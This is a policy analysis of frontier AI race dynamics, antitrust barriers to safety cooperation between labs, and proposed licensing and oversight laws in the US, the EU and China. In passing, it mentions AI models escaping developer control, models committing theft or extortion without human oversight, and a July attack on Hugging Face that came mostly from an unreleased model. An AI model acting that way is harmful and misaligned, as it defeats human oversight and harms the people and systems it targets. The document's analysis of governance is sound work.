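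That result depends heavily on giving a lone winner a payoff of only 2. If the payoff is 9 instead, because the winner's leaders expect to control the system and avoid a war, the required chance that the other side also slows down rises to one in two. If it is more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust is enough to make slowing down the better choice. Someone who favors racing can accept the whole argument about danger and still rank winning alone above both sides slowing down.

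Katzke and Futerman give their own example in which a rational state builds superintelligence despite the danger. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20 percent chance that China will build the system if it doesn't. If it regards both outcomes as equally fatal, it goes ahead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this logic with a model in which players race however large the catastrophe, because they fear coming second more than they value waiting, and the risk of disaster gives them no reason to hold back if a rival will cause it anyway.

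But the 20 percent is a belief about China that can change. If inspections or an agreement brought it below 10 percent, by the same calculation the United States should stop. The racers' case is sound for a government that can't find out what its rival is doing or influence it, but much weaker for one that can. Katzke and Futerman think the enormous data centres such a project would need are hard to hide.

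## Letting rival firms agree on safety: antitrust law and exemptions

Unlike governments, American firms risk punishment in court if they agree to slow down together. In his essay, Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver of antitrust (competition) law. Within a week, subscribers had sued four AI companies, claiming that the companies had already agreed to slow down. Whether firms need a waiver depends on what they want to do together, since courts treat sharing a warning about hackers quite differently from jointly promising to stop training.

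### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court has long limited the ban to unreasonable restraints. The section also requires an agreement between at least two parties, so a company that independently decides to delay a model doesn't violate it, even if it hopes its rivals will follow.

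Courts condemn some agreements as *illegal per se*, including price fixing, dividing up markets, rigging bids and restricting output, without asking whether they did harm or what the parties intended. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The plaintiff has to show harm first. If the defendants then show a benefit, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a milder restriction would have achieved it.

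A restriction that would be illegal per se on its own can still be judged under the more lenient rule of reason if it is an *ancillary restraint*, one that serves a legitimate joint project and is reasonably necessary to it. Suppose two laboratories build a shared facility for testing models, and each promises not to use the other's confidential results in its own products. The promise limits competition a little, but neither laboratory would hand over its models without it. A promise to release nothing for six months would be much harder to defend as ancillary, because the facility would work just as well without it.

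Holland & Knight similarly distinguish between firms that agree to slow capability development and firms that jointly fund safety research but set their own timetables. They think a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement that a court has classed as a naked output restriction.

### Four kinds of cooperation, from safest to riskiest

Safety cooperation can range from an email about a suspicious account to a halt in training. The ranking below is rough, and an agreement's details could raise or lower its place.

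| Cooperation | Example | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | a warning about accounts that are copying a model's outputs | low | each firm stays free to decide what to build and sell |
| Common tests | a jointly written test of hacking skill | low to moderate | firms may learn about each other's unreleased products, or use the test to shut out a rival |
| Shared release conditions | no release until a model passes the test | high | the agreement affects when products reach customers |
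| Agreed slowdown | no new frontier training for six months | highest | it resembles an agreement to restrict output |

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, issued a policy statement saying they did not see that law as an obstacle to legitimate sharing of technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* recommends the statement as a model for warnings about AI vulnerabilities and incidents, but describes it as unlikely to settle questions about release dates or the pace of development.

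AI companies share less threat information than the low legal risk would suggest. Their main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, isn't a member, and neither are any start-ups.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony by the forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, about distillation. Evidence of a campaign to copy American models this way is scattered across many companies, so one firm may see suspicious accounts while another sees the network they come from. Meserole said that antitrust law had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they hadn't discussed how to counter it.

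Shared tests raise more antitrust risk when they involve unreleased models, because a firm that tests a rival's next product learns what is coming and roughly when. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025 but focused on models that were already public. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that fear of regulators may be the reason.

Companies can also misuse a safety standard to keep competitors out. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited some 230 people to join the association that wrote an influential American fire-safety code, and to vote against including a rival plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube* (1988) that antitrust law applied to this conduct.

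Rival firms can have good security reasons to agree on release conditions. Anthropic first gave Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, only to trusted partners, who used it to improve their defences. A narrow release also makes a model harder to distil. But if another American company sells a comparable model to everyone, Chinese developers can distil that one instead, so the precaution may work only if several firms take it together. Just Security warns that such an agreement could look like an output restriction under antitrust law. Firms would face the same legal problem if they wanted to give the government longer than the 30-day voluntary review in a recent executive order, but each was afraid to delay its release unless the others did too.

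An agreed slowdown is the hardest case for antitrust law, and its design matters. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The other developers then pause work on similar models until the danger has been investigated and reduced.

Developers face little legal risk if each decides for itself whether to pause, but a formal agreement to pause could be illegal per se. A middle option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this more defensible, but one firm's failed test would still hold back another firm's product.

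To work, a pause needs commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating, all of which help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. OpenAI's charter is an older example of this problem. In it, the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting the other project would probably require that project's consent, which could turn a unilateral promise into an agreement between competitors.

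### Whether safety is a defence

Lawyers who doubt that safety could justify a slowdown usually cite *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society defended its ethics code's ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". On this view, Congress has already decided that competition is good for the public, so an industry can't ask a court to find that competition in its own field is too dangerous.

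That reasoning seems to cover AI quite directly. A laboratory that defends a slowdown on the grounds that racing leads to unsafe models makes much the same argument as the engineers. Just Security adds that public-safety justifications fare poorly even under the rule of reason. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of unnamed antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, one contributor says that the decision arguably prevents courts from balancing lost competition against safety at all. The same contributor worries that if courts could do so, other industries would bring their own social goals to court.

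Preventing a catastrophe is arguably *procompetitive* (good for competition). In *Professional Engineers*, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition is harmful, but it left room for agreements that make a market work better. Customers can't easily judge whether a model is safe, so a common test could let firms compete on safety as well as on speed and price. A disaster could also destroy the market, either directly or by leading governments to ban every firm's products, including those of careful firms.

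The argument is persuasive for common tests, which give buyers information and leave developers free to release what they like. It is weaker for a slowdown, because the firms would withhold products now in return for a safer market later, and a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster to judge whether the exchange was worthwhile. Many cartels could similarly claim to be protecting the long-term health of their industry.

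Felstead mentions a different reply, that frontier AI might be a special case because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought the product. A court might therefore be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed test. Such risks are a good reason for governments to act, but the reply is not really an argument about competition, so *Professional Engineers* is again an obstacle.

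Lower courts have occasionally been more flexible. In 1983 a federal appeals court let the American Medical Association argue that concern for patients had justified its boycott of chiropractors. The association had to show that its concern was genuine and reasonable and that it couldn't have protected patients in a less restrictive way, and it eventually lost. A laboratory defending a pause would likewise have to explain why it couldn't have protected the public by testing its own models for longer.

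### Asking the government together

Antitrust law lets competitors petition the government together, even for a law that would hurt their rivals. The Supreme Court established this protection in two 1960s cases, *Noerr* and *Pennington*. It applies whatever the petitioners' motives, unless the petition is a sham. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can therefore draft a pacing bill together and lobby for it.

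The protection covers the request and any restriction the government then imposes, but not a private agreement to follow the proposed rules while Congress considers them. It also didn't protect the steel companies in *Allied Tube*, because they had pressured a private association, not a legislature. Firms that support the employees' letter, which asks the US government to help develop tools for pacing, are protected as long as they do no more than support its request.

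### Agency guidance and review letters

The mildest remedy would be for antitrust enforcers to explain what cooperation they will tolerate. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on cooperation between competitors, including "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they relied on outdated policy statements and no longer reflected the case law. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

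In February 2026 the two agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance. The FTC invited comments until 24 April on subjects such as algorithmic pricing, data sharing and joint licensing. Its examples did not include AI safety, but RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and several other organisations asked for guidance on it in their comments. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still under way.

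The September essay reopened the question. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the administration was considering updating the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. In mid-November, the Chamber's experts were still discussing AI safety guidance as something the agencies might issue.

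Firms would learn from guidance when two federal agencies are unlikely to sue. Courts may find the guidance persuasive, but it doesn't bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The agencies' 2014 cybersecurity statement left enough uncertainty that Congress passed an exemption for sharing cyber threat information in December 2015.

Firms can get a more specific answer from a *business review letter*, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Several of the Chamber's experts liked this route, but one asked for "prompt (!)" replies. Just Security says that reviews often take months, which makes them of little use to a researcher who has just found a vulnerability. The delay matters less for a slowdown, since the firms could plan it in advance and would have to settle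 its terms anyway.

By 17 September, no frontier laboratory had asked Woodward for a meeting, though he said any that wanted one would get it. By 7 October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A review letter would be narrower. The firms would have to commit to a particular plan before they got one, and the department could refuse to approve the plan.

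### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

Congress has already relaxed the antitrust rules for joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason and can't treat it as illegal per se. If the partners notify the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages, not triple damages. The act defines joint ventures broadly to include theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. Two companies that wanted to build and run safety tests together could probably use it.

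An agreed slowdown almost certainly falls outside the act. Felstead says that the act expressly excludes agreements to restrict output. The statutory definition also excludes agreements that restrict a partner's other research and development, such as a promise not to train a larger model, unless the restriction is reasonably needed to protect confidential information or the venture's results. Exclusion doesn't make the slowdown illegal, but it leaves the firms subject to ordinary antitrust law and exposed to treble damages.

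Firms might try to attach a slowdown to a genuine research venture, arguing that they can't study a class of models safely while everyone is building the next one. The exclusion would still be an obstacle, and the longer the slowdown lasted compared with the research, the more it would look like the agreement's real purpose. Felstead proposes that Congress amend the act to allow output restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, subject to a time limit and a transparent review.

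The act can be inconvenient even for ordinary safety work. It suits formal ventures that sign contracts and notify the government, and Just Security points out that researchers who want to compare notes quickly will often do neither.

### A bill that would allow pacing

On 23 July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, joined by one House sponsor from each party. The bill follows the 2015 cybersecurity exemption but would also let firms agree to slow down.

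One part protects firms that exchange information or help one another against a "covered" security risk. Another protects agreements to delay or limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI to reduce such a risk. Firms that want to make such an agreement must first send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction.

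The covered risks are:

- theft, distillation or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an entity that one of them controls, in a way that significantly threatens national security;
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, contain or switch off an AI system;
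- autonomous self-improvement that creates a substantial risk of any of these;
- weak security that could lead to one of them or give access to one of the four countries.

The list covers Amodei's main reasons for pacing. For example, companies could agree to wait 60 days before using a new model to build its successor, if their purpose was to keep control over it. The exemption would not cover a delay meant to give workers time to adapt to automation, because unemployment isn't on the list.

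Firms that are sued bear the burden of proving that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk. The definition allows other purposes only if they account for no more than an insubstantial part of the action. Firms that receive information must also have reasonable internal controls to limit its use for other purposes.

Companies preparing to sell shares or protecting a lead would find this test hard to meet. A plaintiff could ask for every internal message in which somebody mentioned that a delay would save money or hold back a competitor. The bill would give firms a defence they don't have now, but they might have to litigate for years to use it.

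The bill is otherwise quite permissive. Firms must notify the department but don't need its approval. The bill sets no waiting period after the notice and no maximum length for a delay. The clause that rules out price fixing, market division and boycotts applies by its terms only to information sharing, so the exclusive-purpose test would have to exclude those abuses from an agreement to delay.

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement if the firms failed to prove their purpose, or if he showed that the agreement, even one made in good faith, was reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. But the notices would be confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Secrecy makes sense for a notice that describes how to break into a model, but it would leave customers, smaller competitors and journalists dependent on the Justice Department to notice a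 bad agreement.

A Just Security article describes abuse as highly unlikely. Its writers developed an earlier proposal of this kind and advised the bill's sponsors, so they know the design well but are not neutral about it.

Senators also tried to add an exemption to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. They had secured a narrow version earlier in 2026, before later negotiations, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). In mid-November, antitrust experts were still arguing about whether Congress should create any exemption.

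### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent a nationwide class of paying subscribers. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable.

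The alleged agreement took place largely in public. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs date most of it to 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis each responded favourably. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin the work. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reports that the complaint cites that remark and Amodei's request for a waiver.

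The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, because section 1 doesn't prohibit companies from making the same choice independently. Each company could have read the essay, agreed with it and then decided on its own what to do. Altman's remark is also ambiguous, since he was talking about giving people confidence in safety and didn't promise to delay any particular model. But an agreement can be public and unwritten. If a company announces that it will slow down if its rivals do, and the rivals publicly accept, a court could find an offer and an acceptance.

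The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their complaint therefore avoids the legal protection for jointly petitioning the government and focuses on what the companies allegedly agreed among themselves.

The case has so far produced a procedural ruling, which gives firms no guidance on whether pacing is legal. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoked arbitration, which would take the dispute out of court. The plaintiffs opposed this in October (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge then refused to split SpaceXAI off (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, published on 16 November).

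A hypothetical example shows why companies take such a case seriously even if they expect to win. Suppose 10 million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and an illegal slowdown makes the service worth 10 percent less to them for a year.

- The subscribers pay 10 million × $20 × 12 = $2.4 billion over the year.
- Their loss is 10 percent of that, or $240 million.
- Treble damages come to $720 million, plus the plaintiffs' legal fees.

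Each defendant is liable for the whole amount and can't make the others pay a share, so a company that joined reluctantly could end up paying all of it. If the National Cooperative Research and Production Act applied and the firms had notified the government, the damages would be $240 million. If the loss of value lasted three months, the damages would be a quarter as much.

Plaintiffs would find the 10 percent figure the hardest to prove. They would need to show which models the companies would have released without the agreement, and how much better those models would have been for an ordinary subscriber. A training delay that begins today may not affect anyone's chatbot for months. But a company's lawyers have to advise it before anyone knows what plaintiffs could prove, and the possible liability is large compared with the commercial benefit of attending a safety meeting.

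### A chilling effect or a cartel

Felstead argues that legal uncertainty prevents useful cooperation even where the firms would probably win in court. A company's chief lawyer has little reason to approve years of litigation for a project that brings in no revenue. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason the companies don't cooperate more.

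This evidence comes largely from people who want more cooperation, or from companies that would benefit from an exemption. A company can also blame its lawyers when it doesn't want to help a competitor. Some cooperation is possible under present law. OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also argues that frontier companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests.

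Officials from both parties are sceptical of an exemption. Woodward thinks existing law can accommodate safety cooperation. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, says legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argues that existing laws can deal with dangerous products.

These officials and the firms' lawyers may disagree less than they seem to. Both broadly accept that companies should be able to warn one another about hackers, but they differ over whether the firms need written reassurance first. The disagreement over an agreed slowdown is more fundamental, because some critics see the slowdown itself as the harm antitrust law exists to prevent.

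Ferguson objected that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he questioned the sincerity of companies asking for both. Some lawmakers and smaller technology firms also worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

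An agreement among leading companies to slow down and a mandatory industry standard would limit competition more together than either would alone. If four leading companies agree to slow down and nobody else has to, firms outside the agreement can catch up, so the agreement alone doesn't protect the leaders from competition. They would gain that protection if the government then required every developer to meet a costly standard that the leaders had written together and already met. Smaller firms would face the same fixed costs with less revenue, while the leaders could save on training without fear of falling behind one another.

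Critics of an exemption therefore have good reason to ask who writes the standard and whether its costs rise with the size and danger of the model. Their objection is weaker against a short delay for only the most capable systems, which would burden the leading firms most.

Most of the Chamber's experts rejected an exemption but welcomed guidance. One thought developers had already shown they couldn't look after public safety, and preferred direct regulation. Another suggested a standard-setting organisation. The Chamber doesn't name its contributors or say how many responded, so the survey is useful for their arguments but is weak evidence of how common each view is among antitrust lawyers.

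### How safety cooperation went wrong in the car industry

European law raises the same problem. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit "technical development". An agreement can still be legal if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in the market. An agreement between firms to pace AI development would have to meet all four conditions.

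The European Commission's case against German car makers illustrates what regulators fear. From 2009 to 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held technical meetings about removing harmful nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. The Commission had no objection to their work on a common filler neck or on quality standards for the fluid.

But the companies also agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. They reassured one another that none of them would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Drivers lost the chance to buy a cleaner car, and the public breathed dirtier air. In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. This was the first time the Commission had treated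 a restriction of technical development alone, without price fixing, as a cartel.

A shared AI test could become the same kind of ceiling. Suppose the leading laboratories agree on a test for dangerous hacking skills, and also agree that no company will run additional tests or advertise stricter ones. Every participant could claim to meet the industry standard, and a company that would have done more would no longer have a reason to. An agreement about how many outside evaluators to admit, or how much access they get, could have the same effect.

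Firms can avoid this by agreeing on minimum precautions and leaving each firm free to exceed them. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors make this freedom one condition of the safe harbour for joint sustainability standards. The Schiff–Banks bill has no such condition, though an agreement to limit safety work should fail its exclusive-purpose test. The Attorney General could also challenge such an agreement for increasing the risk, if the department noticed it.

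### Whom an exemption reaches

An exemption permits firms to cooperate but doesn't require them to. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that permission is most useful when both racing and pacing are stable and the firms need to settle on the same one. An exemption can't bind a developer that prefers to keep racing, and the others may then abandon their agreement. A law ordering every developer to stop at a certain point would solve this problem. Felstead notes that it would also largely solve the antitrust problem, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

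An American exemption also has no force over a foreign state or firm. The bill takes its definition of an eligible party from the 2015 cybersecurity act, which excludes foreign governments and the entities they direct and control. American companies therefore couldn't rely on the bill to make a pacing agreement with a state-controlled Chinese laboratory. The bill also wouldn't protect OpenAI and Google from the European Commission if their agreement restricted competition in Europe.

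By acting together, American companies can still limit what Chinese developers can do. If the companies pooled evidence about suspicious accounts and jointly limited access to new models, distilling their models would become slower and more expensive. Chinese developers would then gain less from following behind American firms.

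## Licensing and other duties on developers at home

A legal duty, unlike an antitrust exemption, also binds firms that would rather keep racing. A careful developer can therefore take extra time without fearing that a less careful one will use it to overtake, a protection that Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause did not offer.

### A 60-day test, alone and together

The median stay at the top is about seven weeks. Suppose a developer finishes a model today that would take first place, and a rival will finish a better one in 49 days. If the developer tests its model for 60 days and the rival doesn't test at all, the rival launches on day 49 and the developer on day 60, so the developer never reaches first place with this model. If both firms must test for 60 days, they launch on days 60 and 109, and the developer still gets its 49 days at the top.

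| Length of test | If only the careful firm tests | If both firms test |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 19 days in first place | 49 days in first place |
| 60 days | never first; launches 11 days after the rival | 49 days in first place |
| 90 days | never first; launches 41 days after the rival | 49 days in first place |

The US government has considered similar periods. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the president's June order requests a month of government access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. A month of access need not delay release by a month if officials test a model while its developer is also testing it.

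Firms keep their order only if the tests take equally long. If the rival in the example passes the tests in 20 days, it launches on day 69, and the careful firm leads by only 9 days.

A shared delay before release also doesn't slow development by much. Every model comes out 60 days late, but the time between models stays the same if developers can use each new model internally while they wait. A delay before internal use slows development more. If a firm needs 180 days to build each model with the help of the previous one, a 60-day wait before it may use the new model stretches the cycle to 240 days, so the firm produces models a quarter less often. The legal waiting period that Amodei proposed in November would delay internal use.

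### Four strengths of duty

The law can require developers to disclose what they do or accept outside audits, let a government halt a model, or forbid developers from doing something unless they have prior permission. *Licensing* refers only to the last of these.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a *safety framework*, which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has very similar disclosure rules. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the lawyer Charlie Bullock (2026) points out that a company can comply with California's law without revealing much. He says that xAI's framework describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms, and that California has no realistic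 way to demand more.

Illinois has gone further by requiring outside audits. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by causing developers the least trouble. He attributes this weakness to the state's lack of staff and expertise to run a technical auditing programme for companies in other states, rather than to the law's drafting.

The main federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. Its duties grow with the size of the developer:

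- Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- If a developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months, it must publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit of whether it does.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period must also hire an *independent verification organisation*. This is an outside body with a government licence that judges whether the developer's precautions are good enough.

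The yearly audit can only show whether a company follows its own rules, which may be weak. The verification organisation has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That question is more useful, but there is no agreed way to answer it.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

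Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The department would have to show that a disaster was foreseeable and close, and that it could kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same figures but covers more kinds of harm, including chemical and nuclear weapons, and theft or extortion by a model acting without human oversight.

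The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a *systemic risk*. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

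Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would require prior permission. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that any AI company worth at least $1 billion would need a charter from Congress and new approval every ten years. Smaller companies would apply to a new federal authority. High-risk systems would need separate approval before release, after tests in isolated government facilities. Jayapal has published a framework but hasn't introduced a bill.

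China already has a form of licensing. Under its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, companies whose public services could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, the internet regulator must accept the filing before a company launches a chatbot. The measures don't cover research that a company keeps away from the Chinese public, and the assessment deals largely with the content a service may produce, including on politics.

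| Instrument | Strongest power over a developer | Who decides | A licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | disclosure | the developer, within the state's rules | no |
| Illinois law | audit | an auditor the developer pays | no |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | halt | the Secretary of Commerce, with court review | no, though verification organisations need one |
| Anthropic's draft | halt | a federal judge | no |
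| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | halt | the European Commission | no |
| Jayapal's framework | prior permission | Congress or a new authority | yes |
| China's generative AI measures | prior permission | the internet regulator | in practice, for public services |

Some American proposals go beyond licensing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research and to break into secured systems. Existing models can do both to some extent, so the bill's effect could depend mostly on how that definition is interpreted.

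### Permission without a licensing law

The June executive order included a statement that it did not create any "mandatory governmental licensing". Ten days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, and the company had to withdraw them from everyone. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) that these steps together amount to licensing.

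The think tank opposes Trump on most things, but Bullock, who wants federal safety rules, also calls the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic a de facto licensing regime. After officials removed a competitor's product, firms had good reason not to treat those officials' requests as optional.

The restriction lasted from 12 to 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Those 19 days were nearly two-fifths of a typical stay in first place. An order against one company affects competition as if that company had chosen to test alone.

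A firm also can't tell whether its rivals face the same standard when that standard is secret. The administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models in August and declined to publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president in September to release it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September the administration turned to promises from companies, and Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee.

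The companies have since accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to have the internal team and the auditor in place by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to hold the first committee meeting by then.

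Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and it has no enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). It isn't a licence or a legal duty, so a signatory that skipped its audit would break no statute. But if the signatory told customers it had kept the promise, the FTC might treat that as deception. The agency is already investigating several AI companies for deceptive practices.

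Companies may well keep these promises, because none requires them to delay a model. That also limits what the Accord can do about the race. An auditor might find that a company had rushed its tests, but the company would still fall behind its rivals if it repeated them.

### What triggers the duty

Training compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before a training run begins. It is only a rough guide to danger, since better methods let smaller runs produce the same abilities. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold by regulation but couldn't lower it. If a model trained with a third of 10²⁶ operations could help build a weapon, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

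Revenue and spending tests spare small companies, but whoever drafts the rule has to decide whether a firm must meet both tests or just one. The FRONTIER Act's higher tiers apply only to firms with both high revenue and high spending. Anthropic's policy framework covers a firm with very large models if either its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A race to superintelligence could well produce a laboratory that spends $3 billion a year and sells nothing. Anthropic's framework would cover that laboratory, but under the FRONTIER Act it would have only the lightest duties, provided its affiliates also had little revenue.

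A trigger based on a model's capabilities is closest to the actual concern, but someone has to test the model to find out whether the duty applies. A developer that runs its own tests has a reason not to test thoroughly. A workable law could require developers above a compute or spending threshold to test their models, then use the results to decide which developers must wait. Jayapal's main trigger is a company's valuation, which has little to do with what its models can do, and her framework doesn't yet define "AI company".

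### Training, internal use or release

A rule on training takes effect before a dangerous model exists, when officials know least about it. A rule on release lets officials examine a finished model, but its developer may already have been using it for months. July's attack on Hugging Face, for example, came mostly from a model that OpenAI had not released.

The European act applies mainly to models that companies put on the market, and it exempts research and testing before that point. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally and to report catastrophic risks from that use. Trahan's planned revision would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If automated research is the main danger, rules should start with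 internal use, even though it is the hardest stage for outsiders to observe.

### Who decides, and how fast

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both require evaluators to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. The Secretary of Commerce could then issue an order alone under the FRONTIER Act and defend it afterwards, while under Anthropic's draft the department would have to convince a judge first. Going to court isn't necessarily slow, since federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. But officials might have to prove a technical danger with little more than a three-day-old report.

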